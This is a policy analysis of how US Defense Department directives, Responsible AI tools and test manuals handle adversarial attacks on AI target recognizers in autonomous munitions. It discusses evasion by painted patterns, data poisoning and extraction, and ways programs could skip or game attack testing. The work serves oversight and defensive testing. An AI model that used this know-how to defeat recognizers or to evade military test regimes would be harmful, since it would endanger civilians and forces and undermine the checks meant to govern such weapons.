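In urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in senior review can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver covers the requirements of Section 4 (the review itself) and the paragraph that requires senior approval. It does not include Section 3 or the design duties, so a service with a waiver must still design for adversarial attacks and test. However, the service's work would no longer be checked by the group of officials outside it.

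Waiver requests are most likely in wartime, when an enemy also has the strongest reason to attack the recognizer. The deputy secretary would then have to weigh troops' immediate need for the weapon against a weakness that may not yet be apparent. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. Earlier acts require it to report changes to the directive within 30 days, and to report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

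### What changed from the 2012 text

The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), already required testing against adaptive adversaries, and its list of the causes of failure was nearly identical to the one in the 2023 revision. Breaking Defense reported that advocates and experts said the revision added clarifications without imposing major new limits. The provisions on enemy action changed more than that suggests, and some of the changes go in opposite directions.

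| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| The enemy | "Adaptive adversaries" | The same, with "realistic and practicable countermeasures" added |
| Attacks on AI | No clause | Duty to design for resilience; test against design requirements |
| Test standards | An under secretary oversees their "establishment and enforcement" | The research under secretary oversees their establishment |
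| Changed countermeasures | No rule on reopening an approval | New review for modified weapons if the difference is substantial |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not pick new targets | No such rule; a weapon intended to do so counts as autonomous |
| Waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No exception for the legal review |

Human Rights Watch objects that "sufficient confidence" is weaker than "ensure", and counts six uses of the phrase in the new text and none in the old. The weaker wording is in the policy paragraph, although the opening of Section 3 keeps "ensure". The objection is partly mistaken, because a test can only give some degree of confidence. The problem is that the directive does not state how much confidence is sufficient, or against what enemy.

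Human Rights Watch also criticizes a change in the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 version covered force "resulting in damage to" unintended people or objects, and the 2023 version covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the new wording leaves out civilians harmed by force that was not aimed at them. A Pentagon official told its researchers that the department meant to broaden the definition. Both versions also include unacceptable levels of collateral damage, so the practical difference is probably small.

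The removal of "enforcement" has attracted less comment but may matter more for testing. The 2012 directive gave an under secretary principal responsibility for establishing and enforcing the test standards. The 2023 text adds evaluation metrics and assigns the research under secretary to oversee and evaluate developmental testing, but it does not mention enforcement.

The change on lost communications affects what an armed drone may do when an enemy jams its link. Under the 2012 text, a drone operating semi-autonomously could not then choose its own targets. The 2023 text lets the department build one that does, normally after senior review. The military reason is obvious, since the Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons could operate where communications fail. But an enemy could also jam the link to put the drone into the mode in which no operator checks the recognizer's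 output, and then show the recognizer a truck painted to fool it.

The waiver clause no longer rules out waiving the legal review. This change may have little effect, because another paragraph of the directive still requires the services to conduct legal reviews.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, instructs national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and it requires a review every year afterward. The updated directive must be consistent with the memorandum's policy that agencies ensure the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

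The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including circumstances outside the intended operating conditions. Covering those circumstances would help testers, because an attacker will try to take the weapon outside its intended conditions. But the definition does not mention an enemy or specify the level of performance. The published text uses the term "adversarial attacks" only once, in its definition of "AI incident response", a phrase it uses nowhere else. If the department copied this definition of robustness into the directive and dropped the wording of paragraph 2.9.b.4, the directive would lose its clearest reference to attacks on AI.

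Another passage, which sounds much stronger, requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary has the capability to disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. Taken literally, this would ban the munition, since anyone could degrade it with the right paint. The mention of contracts suggests that the passage is aimed at suppliers that restrict or switch off their products. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, connect a related part of the memorandum, on ending contracts with such companies, to the Pentagon's legal battle with the AI company Anthropic.

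The memorandum's instruction to submit standardized methods for testing and evaluating national security AI may be more useful to testers. The 120-day deadline for submitting them was October 3. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range. These could supply the test that the directive lacks, though agencies will publish the methods only "where appropriate".

Critics of the order worry mainly about speed. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports on a June 12 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth from Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. Gallego credits the existing directive with keeping weapons "suitably robust to adversarial manipulation" and warns that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in a host country after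 such an accident, which gives an enemy a reason to cause one deliberately. This is a good reason to test attacks that misdirect a weapon as well as attacks that hide a target. But the directive's test clauses do less than Gallego suggests, and weapons could fail in this way under the present text too.

Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, is less worried, arguing in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the text was written to adapt to new technology and that the military will prioritize reliable weapons. The armed forces have good reason to want weapons that work, but a service that measures reliability only in tests without an enemy could reject the hardened version of the munition in good faith.

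The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a human operator in the loop, although a defense official told NOTUS that one has always been in the loop under the directive. The Congressional Research Service points out that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. An operator in the loop would help with only some attacks. The operator might notice that the "tank" on the screen is a bus, but has no way to notice a tank that the recognizer never reported.

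Other proposals for rewriting the directive concern its scope. In *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to drones. The current directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so Section 3 may not cover such software, even though an enemy could feed it false data. A poisoned targeting system could misdirect a hundred munitions that had each passed their own tests. Just Security prefers tighter definitions to an overhaul, but it also wants the department to explain where AI that plans attacks belongs.

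The directive's clauses about enemy action are general enough to last, even though countermeasures change fast. Threat models, test methods and thresholds do go out of date, but they would normally go in manuals, so a yearly rewrite of the directive would not by itself update them. The yearly review nonetheless has support from people who otherwise disagree.

The drafters also have to consider the Autonomous Warfare Command, a plan Hegseth announced on September 30. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners want it to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and intend to confer with Congress by the end of December about authority to acquire equipment. The directive requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies to design for adversarial attacks. Other combatant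 commanders have duties only about how they use weapons. Unless the new text adds the Autonomous Warfare Command to the design clause, that clause might not bind a major buyer of drones, although the directive's general policy would still apply to it.

### What Congress may write into law

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would put the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

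The Coons-Reed bill would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that every covered system functions as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, even if the office does not already oversee the program. That would close the gap for cheap munitions. But the bill would also write the weak test clause, "robust according to design requirements", into law, without any equivalent of the duty to design against adversarial attacks and spoofing. Programs would then have even less reason than they do now to write a requirement for resisting attacks.

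Approvals under the bill would last three years. This improves on the directive, which sets no expiry date, because even an unmodified munition would return to the reviewers after the enemy had changed its methods. But an enemy can repaint its trucks much sooner than that, and the bill would treat a "substantially similar variant" as already approved even if the expected countermeasures had changed. The operational test office might also struggle to do the work. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

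## The Pentagon's Responsible AI Pathway and Toolkit

Directive 3000.09 requires AI-equipped weapons to use "robust AI" and refers readers to the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway for what that means. "Responsible AI" is the department's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy, and the Pathway, from June 2022, is the plan for putting that approach into practice. In November 2023 the department added the Toolkit, a questionnaire with supporting tools. The CDAO's notice, *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), presents it as a key deliverable of the Pathway. The Toolkit is the part that a weapons program can work through, and it has the more specific questions about attack.

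### A plan of work for offices

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the department's Responsible AI work in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* traces that work back to five ethical principles the department adopted in February 2020. A May 2021 memorandum set out six "tenets", which the Pathway then divided into 64 tasks called lines of effort. Each task belongs to a particular organization, and many involve building tools, processes and resources for applying the principles. The CDAO provides central guidance, while the services and defense agencies carry out their tasks and must identify the staff and resources themselves.

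The Pathway therefore does reasonably well on the first of the five checks, since it assigns work to named offices. But much of this work is only distantly related to testing a weapon. One of the first lines of effort to be completed had the services and agencies appoint or hire Responsible AI leads. An office can finish a task like that, or deliver a set of test tools on time, even if no program has attacked its own model. Because these tasks belong to offices, a munition can't fail them, and completing them produces no result that would stop a munition from moving forward.

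### The reliable and governable principles

Two of the five principles behind the Pathway, both quoted in full in the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, are relevant to deliberate attack. Under the "reliable" principle, AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and its safety, security and effectiveness are subject to testing within those uses throughout its life. The word "security" implies an opponent, but a narrowly defined use can exclude an opponent's attacks from testing. Suppose the invented munition's defined use is to find military trucks from 500 meters up in daylight. A truck with painted stripes is still a military truck, so tests within that use ought to include some. If the program instead defines the use as finding trucks in standard military colors, its testers can satisfy the principle without testing any striped trucks.

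The "governable" principle requires the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. The Toolkit's example of how to apply it is an object-detection project. It recommends tools that estimate how competent the model is to judge a given case, such as measures of the model's uncertainty and detectors for inputs unlike the training data. These might well help with a bus that an enemy has painted to look like a tank, because the munition could abort when the model was unsure. They would help much less with a hidden tank. If the recognizer never reports a candidate, the software has no doubtful judgment to flag, and aborting the attack is what the enemy wanted anyway. A detector that examined the whole image might notice an odd pattern, although Vassilev and colleagues report that such detection is hard in general.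 So the governable principle, like the directive's definition of minimizing failures, focuses on unintended action more than on failure to act.

### How a program works through the Toolkit

The Toolkit takes a project through seven stages, from the first idea to use in the field, with a set of questions at each. According to the CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*, it builds on earlier worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and on NIST's general framework for managing AI risk. Labels on each question show which role is responsible for the answer and which others to consult or inform. The team also writes "Statements of Concern", short descriptions of a risk or opportunity, and tracks them through the later stages.

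For the munition, the most useful question may come at the second stage, before there is a model to attack. The Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* instructs the team to frame its requirements in operational terms and to include "a complete set of situations and conditions expected". Russian forces paint their trucks in stripes, so a complete set would include painted trucks. If the team writes them into the requirements, the directive's test clause covers them too.

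The same stage includes a question about processes for avoiding, identifying and mitigating "compromise or misuse". Here the team could write a Statement of Concern such as "The enemy will paint vehicles so that the recognizer misses them", with an estimate of its likelihood and impact, and options for reducing it. But the team would have to think of that entry itself. Several of the Department of Defense's *examples of statements of concern* are about personal data, and the only one about threat actors describes them exploiting weaknesses in the system's architecture. The proposed remedies are to evaluate those weaknesses and adopt "zero trust", a way of designing networks that checks every request for access, and neither would help the recognizer detect a painted vehicle.

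The Department of Defense's third-stage questions come closest to requiring a pass mark. The team has to consider whether every requirement and every Statement of Concern has a suitable method of assessment and "benchmarks of success and failure". A team that took this seriously would choose a figure before the test, such as the share of painted trucks that the recognizer must find. It would also have to decide which errors matter more, because raising the recognizer's threshold reduces the number of buses reported as tanks but also makes it miss more tanks and makes it easier for paint to hide them.

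Several third-stage questions about data are also relevant to poisoning. They cover who has access to the data, how the team records its origin, and whether any irregularities come from "natural or adversarial perturbation". Another question applies these checks to data the team later uses to update the model, which would include combat footage.

Testing comes at the fifth stage, where the Department of Defense has teams consider whether the system and its components have "been tested for robustness against" four things: natural and adversarial perturbations; adversarial attack; drift or data poisoning; and human error and unintended or malicious use. This list is more specific than anything in Directive 3000.09. It separates attacks on the finished model from attacks on its data, but omits attacks that extract information about the model.

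The question doesn't specify who should attack the recognizer, what the attacker should know or how many attempts to make. If one engineer lays a printed random pattern on the roof of a truck and the recognizer still finds the truck, the team can truthfully answer yes. That answer would be close to worthless, because Woo and Lee's composed pattern reduced their detector's confidence far more than a random one did. The instruction to use red-teaming begins with "if applicable", and the page lets the project decide whether it applies.

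Teams are also asked whether they have carried out a security review or threat modeling. In the interactive form, where teams type in their answers, the Department of Defense replaces this question with an instruction to describe the security review and the authorization that followed. The change is small, but a conventional cybersecurity review could satisfy the new wording without addressing what an enemy might do to the camera's view.

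At the sixth stage, the Department of Defense asks whether operational testing took place "on the operational hardware". This is a good question to ask about a munition because the developers may have compressed its model. The seventh stage covers monitoring and retraining in service.

For the tests, a team can use the Department of Defense's *RAI Tools List*, which has about 70 open-source tools. According to its disclaimer, the tools are examples, and listing one does not mean the department approves it. Attack tools existed when the Toolkit was new. The CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defenses, and Armory, a testbed for running them.

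### Scoring the risk of paint

The team can rank its concerns using the Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, which the Toolkit incorporates. The guide scores each risk by its likelihood, in four bands, and its consequence, in four grades. In its example, mitigation changes a risk with extreme consequences from "likely" to "very unlikely", which lowers its score from 12 to 4. These scores are consistent with multiplying a likelihood from 1 to 4 by a consequence from 1 to 4.

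The guide also gives an example rule for accepting risk, under which every score must be below 6. Suppose the team grades a missed tank as "major", which would be 3 on this scale. In the earlier illustration, the enemy attacked the recognizer in 30% of encounters and succeeded in half of those. If the team scores the chance of an attack, 30% counts as "unlikely" (about 21% to 50%), so the score of 2 × 3 = 6 is too high. If it scores the chance that the enemy attacks and makes the munition miss, 15% counts as "very unlikely", so the score of 1 × 3 = 3 is acceptable.

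The second reading is probably more natural, but its answer holds only until the enemy changes its habits. Once the enemy paints every vehicle, the munition misses half the time, and the score goes back up to 6 even though the weapon hasn't changed. The guide recommends reassessing risk throughout a system's life. A team that follows this advice would catch the change if somebody is collecting reports of misses from the front.

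The figure of 6 is an example, and the decision maker must set the real limits. The sample rule also requires zero risk of human harm, which no munition could meet, so a weapons program would have to write its own rule. If a system exceeds the limits, its fielding "should be escalated appropriately", but the guide doesn't specify to whom. The guide also states that its questions are not criteria for deciding whether a system goes ahead.

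### What happens when the answer is no

The Toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own. The Department of Defense marks some questions as gates that a team should address before moving to the next stage, but passing a gate is only recommended, and each project may define its own measures and thresholds. A team that answers "no" to the question about adversarial attack can continue without breaking any rule. It could also complete the whole process without attacking its own model.

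The Toolkit is linked to one binding rule, Directive 3000.09, which requires projects to show that they have plans for consistency with the ethical principles and the Pathway. The Toolkit's documentation could serve as evidence of those plans, and the department listed a documentation package for the directive's reviews as "in development". Senior reviewers could refuse approval if the documentation showed that a project had not tested against certain attacks, but their authority to do so would come from the directive.

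Who reads a team's answers depends largely on the project. The team can export them to a file to support a legal review or an application for authority to operate, the security approval a system needs. The sixth-stage questions also mention dashboards for senior officials, but none of this guarantees that anyone outside the program will read the answer about attack. Some of the most important answers may also be missing from the file. The CDAO's current web page, *AI Assurance Toolkit*, offers the Toolkit at impact levels 2 and 5, which are for unclassified information. The pattern that most reliably defeats a munition would probably be classified, so the team would have to record it elsewhere.

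### The case for a voluntary questionnaire

In his slides *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, Matthew Johnson (2025), the department's chief of Responsible AI, argues for the Toolkit by pointing to the rapid pace of the technology, gaps in the workforce and immature testing methods. In those conditions a questionnaire can be valuable, especially to a small team in which nobody has heard of an adversarial patch. Its questions can introduce the team to the threat while a change requires only a new paragraph in a requirements document instead of a contract modification.

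The record is also useful because, if munitions begin to miss in combat, investigators could check whether the team foresaw painted trucks, what it did about them and who accepted the remaining risk. Making the process voluntary has some benefit too, since people may describe a weakness more candidly when the answer can't end their project. The earlier slides *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) present this kind of assurance as a military advantage. This is surely true for adversarial attack, because a commander who knows that paint defeats a munition can use a different weapon.

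But these benefits depend on teams wanting to find flaws in their own systems. The Toolkit's guide also promotes the documentation as a way to show due diligence quickly if a project comes under scrutiny, so that its owners can concentrate on the mission. A team that mainly wants to show due diligence would have little reason to look for a better pattern after the first one failed to fool the recognizer. Johnson's slides also describe a "Rapid Deployment" version with only the most essential questions. Teams in a hurry will choose it, so the selection of those questions is important.

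Evidence on actual use is limited and only moderately encouraging. GAO surveyed 10 officials about 10 AI projects, some of which were for finding targets automatically. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the six tenets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and 10 officials can't represent the 378 AI uses that the department had reported by February 2026. Still, the misaligned requirements are worrying for adversarial attack, because under the directive a missing requirement can mean a missing test. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memorandum behind the tenets is "not a department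 instruction".

### Whether the documents still stand

The Pathway remained in force in late 2026, at least formally. GAO's October report treats it as current guidance and cites it on how the CDAO and the services divide the work. The Toolkit is still available, but the CDAO has renamed it the AI Assurance Toolkit. Its web page no longer uses the phrase "Responsible AI", but describes a self-evaluation that still follows the department's ethical principles.

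The department has changed what it means by "Responsible AI". Its January 2026 AI strategy has a section titled "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", which, as Defense One (2026) reports, promises "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". According to GAO, the strategy specifies that Responsible AI is to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. That concerns the terms on which companies supply their models and doesn't affect whether a painted roof can fool a recognizer. The directive refers to the Pathway by name, so the meaning of "robust AI" should not have changed. But a program manager who hears that Responsible AI now means freedom from suppliers' restrictions has less reason to look for a duty to resist attack in a document with that phrase in its title.

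The organization behind the documents has weakened more clearly than the documents themselves. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Responsible AI office had filled three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026, and GAO considers it unlikely that the department will fill the rest. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to GAO findings in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), and it still has no charter. Officials blamed other priorities. Four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The department agreed to GAO's recommendations on the council and the staffing but had not carried them out by October 22.

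The department also placed the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering in August 2025. The CDAO now reports to the official with whom it shares the directive's task of writing testable requirements for AI. The two may agree on requirements faster, but the CDAO no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary, which would have been useful if they disagreed about how much attack testing a weapon needs.

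The Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide*, which users are meant to read alongside the Toolkit, could fill some of the gap. It sets out security priorities for both the AI model and its infrastructure. The simplest way to fix "robust AI" would be for the drafters now rewriting Directive 3000.09 to define the term in the directive itself, with an explicit reference to an enemy. Keeping the reference to the Pathway would leave the clause dependent on a 2022 strategy that few people are assigned to maintain, while deleting it without a replacement would let each program decide what its AI must be robust against.

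## The Pentagon's test manuals and guidebooks

Directive 3000.09 requires the services to design weapons that resist adversarial attack, and the Responsible AI Toolkit has questions about testing for this resistance, but neither contains a test procedure. Two offices separately write the lower-level documents that do. The operational test office covers operational testing and live-fire testing, in which testers attack a system with real threats or fire a weapon at realistic targets. The under secretary for research and engineering covers developmental testing.

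The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) and a set of manuals that took effect the same day, December 9, 2024, govern operational and live-fire testing. *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) still governs developmental testing. It also has sections on operational testing, but the new policy supersedes them wherever the two conflict, according to the Defense Acquisition University's presentation *DOT&E OT&E/LFT&E Instruction Overview* (2024).

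Oddly, a binding manual covers operational testing of a weapon's AI, while developmental testing, when engineers could still fix a recognizer cheaply, is guided mostly by advice.

### A requirement to attack the model

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has the most direct test requirement. Survivability and lethality testing of AI-enabled systems "must" include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Unlike the directive's test clause, this one does not refer back to requirements that each program writes for itself, so a program must test evasion even if its own requirements don't mention it.

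Survivability testing examines whether a system withstands attack, and lethality testing examines whether a weapon has its intended effect on a target. Tests of attacks on the invented munition could fall under either. Paint doesn't harm the munition, so a test with painted trucks is mainly a lethality test. A test with poisoned training photographs fits better under survivability. The clause applies to both kinds of test.

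The manual's glossary is less precise and has no entry for "counter-AI techniques". Its definition of evasion, a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system into inaccurate results, fits a painted roof well. But it defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, which is an ordinary use of AI rather than an attack. Under a literal reading, a program could test for extraction by running its own recognizer. Extraction was presumably meant to refer to the privacy attacks on NIST's list.

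A second passage weakens the requirement. Manual 5000.101 separates tests of the model by itself from tests of the model inside the weapon. Testing the model by itself "may include" evaluating its performance under adversarial attack, so a program could skip that evaluation. Skipping it would be a serious loss, because a red team can try thousands of digital patterns on the recognizer overnight and print the best few, but can fly only a limited number of passes over real trucks. Without the laboratory tests, the team would mostly be guessing which patterns to try on the range.

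There is a good argument that the laboratory test is compulsory anyway. The evasion clause also requires programs to follow the manual on survivability and lethality, under which live-fire testing starts early, with components and sub-components. The recognizer is a component, so the duty to test evasion should apply to it before it goes into a munition. A manager short of time would cite the word "may" to argue that the test is optional, and the manual does not settle the matter.

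The manual does well on the first of the five checks. It binds the heads of the services and other parts of the department, who act through acquisition executives, program managers and test organizations. The under secretary for acquisition enforces it for programs on which that official makes the main decisions. The operational test office must approve any exception for systems on its oversight list. The manual itself names no one to approve exceptions for systems off the list, which might include a cheap munition.

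The manual also concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labeled examples, as they did with the recognizer. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them "mature". The evasion clause therefore doesn't apply to a language model that plans strikes or a drone that learned to maneuver by trial and error.

### Paint as an enemy countermeasure

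The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024) on survivability and lethality covers all kinds of weapons and excludes no type of AI, but its specific references to attacks on AI are weak. A table of places where an enemy might interfere with a system includes AI, with the instruction to "consider adversarial AI/data attacks". The manual also lists "AI-based threats" among the threats that testers should represent, though the phrase seems more likely to mean enemy weapons that use AI than attacks on the department's own AI-enabled weapons.

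Its general rules for offensive weapons are more useful. Planners must evaluate how enemy countermeasures, defenses and tactics change a weapon's effect on its target. The final report must assess how far the enemy can reduce that effect through "signature management", meaning anything that makes a vehicle harder to detect. Painting a truck counts whether or not the paint exploits a weakness in machine learning, so the requirement applies even if officials think adversarial attacks matter only in the laboratory.

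However, the official may not have to test these enemy measures. The outline for test plans calls for "testing or analysis" of them, so a program could calculate their effect instead of measuring it. Engineers can estimate reasonably well how thicker armor changes a warhead's effect, but nobody can yet calculate how a recognizer with millions of parameters will respond to a new pattern.

Manual 5000.99 also requires testers to represent, where applicable, the enemy's most likely and most dangerous "validated courses of action". They must use newly discovered weaknesses to try to disrupt the mission while ordinary users carry it out. So if a red team finds a pattern that defeats the recognizer in the laboratory, testers should paint it on trucks when soldiers try out the munition. An enemy played this way comes close to the adaptive adversary in Directive 3000.09.

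The word "validated" makes it harder to include computed patterns in tests. Intelligence staff can easily validate striped trucks, since Russia already uses them, but would find it harder to validate a computed pattern that no army has fielded. Such a pattern could become the most dangerous threat as soon as the enemy recovers an unexploded munition. Planners can still include it, because the manual advises them to consider whole families of threats when they lack details about a particular one.

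The reporting rules reflect testers' greater experience with older threats. For jamming, a report must state the ratio of jamming power to signal strength at which the system's performance degrades, and how long the jamming takes to work. For cyberattacks, it must include details such as the tools used, the access gained and a time-stamped record of the attackers' commands. The manual has no such list for attacks on a model. A report could therefore state that the recognizer withstood an evasion test but omit how many patterns the red team tried and whether the team had access to the model's parameters, and a reader could learn almost nothing from that result.

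### What goes into the test plan

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) requires every program to have an overall test plan. The plan must describe and justify the threats that testers will use, and its survivability measures must cover "threats to AI components". The operational test office must approve the plan before any operational or live-fire test starts. For programs not on that office's oversight list, the official responsible for the program's main decisions must approve it instead. If a plan for testing a target recognizer doesn't include trucks painted to fool it, the approver can send the plan back before anyone spends money on a range.

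Manual 5000.99 also requires the test team to look for weak or missing requirements on survivability and lethality, and to check whether testers could evaluate each one with statistical confidence. The program manager must use the findings when writing the contract. This partly fixes the weakness in the directive's test clause. A program can still end up without a requirement covering adversarial attack, but the test team should have reported the omission in writing.

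Manual 5000.100 comes closest to setting a pass mark. It requires a program's test plan to include a table linking each decision about the program to the criteria that the system "needs to meet" before it moves on. The manual gives no figures for these criteria and does not require any of them to concern adversarial attack, so a manager could list only range, weight and accuracy in clear weather.

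Manual 5000.101 requires the plan to include measures of the model's performance such as accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is the share of real targets that the model finds, and precision is the share of its reported targets that are real. Paint that hides a tank lowers recall, and a pattern that makes a bus look like a tank lowers precision. Both figures can conceal an attack. If testers show the model 200 trucks, 10 of them painted with an enemy pattern, and it finds 188 of the 190 plain trucks but none of the painted ones, its recall is 94% even though the pattern worked every time. The plan must also explain how the program will derive further measures to suit its mission. A separate recall figure for painted trucks would be an obvious one, but the manual does not name it.

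The plan must also give the sample size for each test and, "where appropriate", its confidence and power. Power is the probability that a good enough system passes. For example, the recognizer might be required to find at least 80% of the trucks that a red team has painted. If it finds 14 out of 14, the testers have met the usual 95% confidence standard, because a recognizer that finds exactly 80% would do this only about 4% of the time (0.8^14). But a recognizer that finds 90%, comfortably above the requirement, would pass only 23% of the time (0.9^14). With 100 trucks and up to 13 misses allowed, the 80% recognizer would pass just under 5% of the time and the 90% recognizer about 88% of the time.

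Testers can run a hundred trials without using up a hundred munitions by flying the camera and its computer on a reusable drone. The trials have to be reasonably independent, though. A hundred passes over one truck with one pattern mostly test that pattern, but a program could report them as a sample of 100.

### Data that the developer never sees

If a contractor knew which patterns the red team would use, it could add them to the training photographs, and the recognizer would pass without learning anything about paint in general. Manual 5000.101 guards against this by separating four sets of data. Developers train the model on one set and tune it on another. They share a third with the testers so that everyone measures the model in the same way. Developers never see the fourth, an independent set that has no items in common with the others.

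The independent set must represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data. In a war like the one in Ukraine, that ought to include some painted trucks. But the manual describes the set's purpose as showing robustness to "changing operational and environmental conditions", without mentioning an enemy. It also bases the set on existing scenarios, such as those the department uses for defense planning, and these could predate the painted trucks.

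The manual also helps testers attack the model with full knowledge of it. Program managers must ensure that test organizations have access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and test organizations work with the manager on contract terms that also cover the trained parameters. Manual 5000.100 requires contracts to give testers access to the training data and the results of algorithm evaluations. Contractors have often withheld such data, so these clauses could affect the quality of attack tests more than the evasion clause does. But access depends on the contract, and a manager who buys an existing product may have little room to negotiate.

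Operational testers must define when a test is adequate. The examples in Manual 5000.101 measure how much the test images differ from the training images and how closely they match the places where the weapon will operate. Such measures would reveal that a test used only photographs taken at noon, but not that the attacker in the test was weak. A roof with random colors may differ from the training images as much as a roof with Woo and Lee's composed pattern, which is a much more effective attack.

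### Retesting when the model or the enemy changes

Directive 3000.09 does not clearly require a new review when the enemy uses new paint but the munition stays the same. The manuals cover such changes better. The test team's risk assessment, which describes how an enemy might attack the system and recommends tests, must be updated as the threat changes, even after fielding. The test plan must include a way to monitor changes in the design or environment that might require more tests, and must identify which measures testers will need to repeat because of factors such as "the rapidly changing threat environment".

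The program manager has to write down the criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding. Manual 5000.101 doesn't specify what those criteria should be, so the official whose budget pays for retesting also decides when it is necessary. For the munition, sensible triggers might be any retraining, a confirmed new enemy paint pattern, and a rise in reported misses. If the only trigger is a major software release, new tests won't be required even if the enemy repaints its entire army.

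A program that retrains its recognizer often could not paint 100 trucks for every update. The manual requires test organizations to automate testing as far as possible, including security tests and regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. A program could keep a library of every pattern that had defeated the recognizer and test each new version against it. That would not reveal new weaknesses, so the red team would still have to try new attacks from time to time.

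Testers also have to evaluate the model on the planned hardware and software or in another operational environment, and consider the effects of compressing it to fit a small computer. Vassilev and colleagues warned that compression can add weaknesses, so running an attack library only on the laboratory version would miss some of them.

### Advice for developmental testers

The guidebooks cover an earlier stage, when changing the recognizer costs less. The Department of Defense released its guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February 2025. It defines robustness in terms of the worst inputs, which suits attack testing, but programs may still report only average accuracy. The Department of Defense (2025) completed its guidebook on autonomous systems that September, and the policy chapter introduces Directive 3000.09 and Instruction 5000.89. Both guidebooks cover munitions that choose their own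 targets, but neither requires developers to attack the model in testing.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from its developmental test office, describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging". That is a fair reason not to prescribe a particular attack, but a weaker reason for having no requirement at all, because the operational manual requires an evasion test and leaves the method to the testers. A slide from CSIAC (2025), one of the department's information centers, shows a "Future 5000.DT" alongside Instruction 5000.98, which suggests that the department planned a developmental counterpart.

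Cyber testing does have a binding developmental manual, the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026). It took effect on February 25, 2026, and applies to research projects and prototypes as well as formal programs. The manual was still a draft in July 2025, when Standard (2025), a deputy director in the developmental test office, reported that its legal review was complete.

The AI row in its table of possible points of attack directs planners to consider poisoning of training data and model parameters, model extraction, and "altered analytics and other attacks". Evasion is missing unless it counts as one of the other attacks. The omission makes sense in a cyber manual, since an attacker can attempt evasion by painting a truck, without breaking into a network. But it leaves the attack most likely to be used against the munition without its own binding procedure for developmental testing.

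The cyber manual has the firmest rules on how to run a test. Testers must be independent of the developers. The test plan may not leave out a component because someone knows it will fail, and the team may not change the plan for that reason. The team must record every departure from the plan. If a product has a vulnerability that endangers the mission, the team must recommend whether the government should accept it or return it to the contractor, and the program manager then decides.

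Applying the cyber rules to evasion attacks would prevent officials from avoiding tests of known weaknesses, a familiar practice. Suppose the contractor's engineers already know that a certain checkered pattern defeats the recognizer. The cyber rules would require the team to keep the pattern in the test and report the failure. Under a guidebook, the program could describe the pattern as a known limitation and use its range time for something else.

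The department was adding to these documents in 2026, and its new cyber manual still took its authority from Instruction 5000.89. The *DT&E of Software Guidebook* page, which carries the department's new name, the Department of War, still lists the AI guidebook as available guidance. But Manual 5000.101 takes part of its authority from Directive 3000.09, so President Trump's order to rewrite the directive could lead to changes in the manual.

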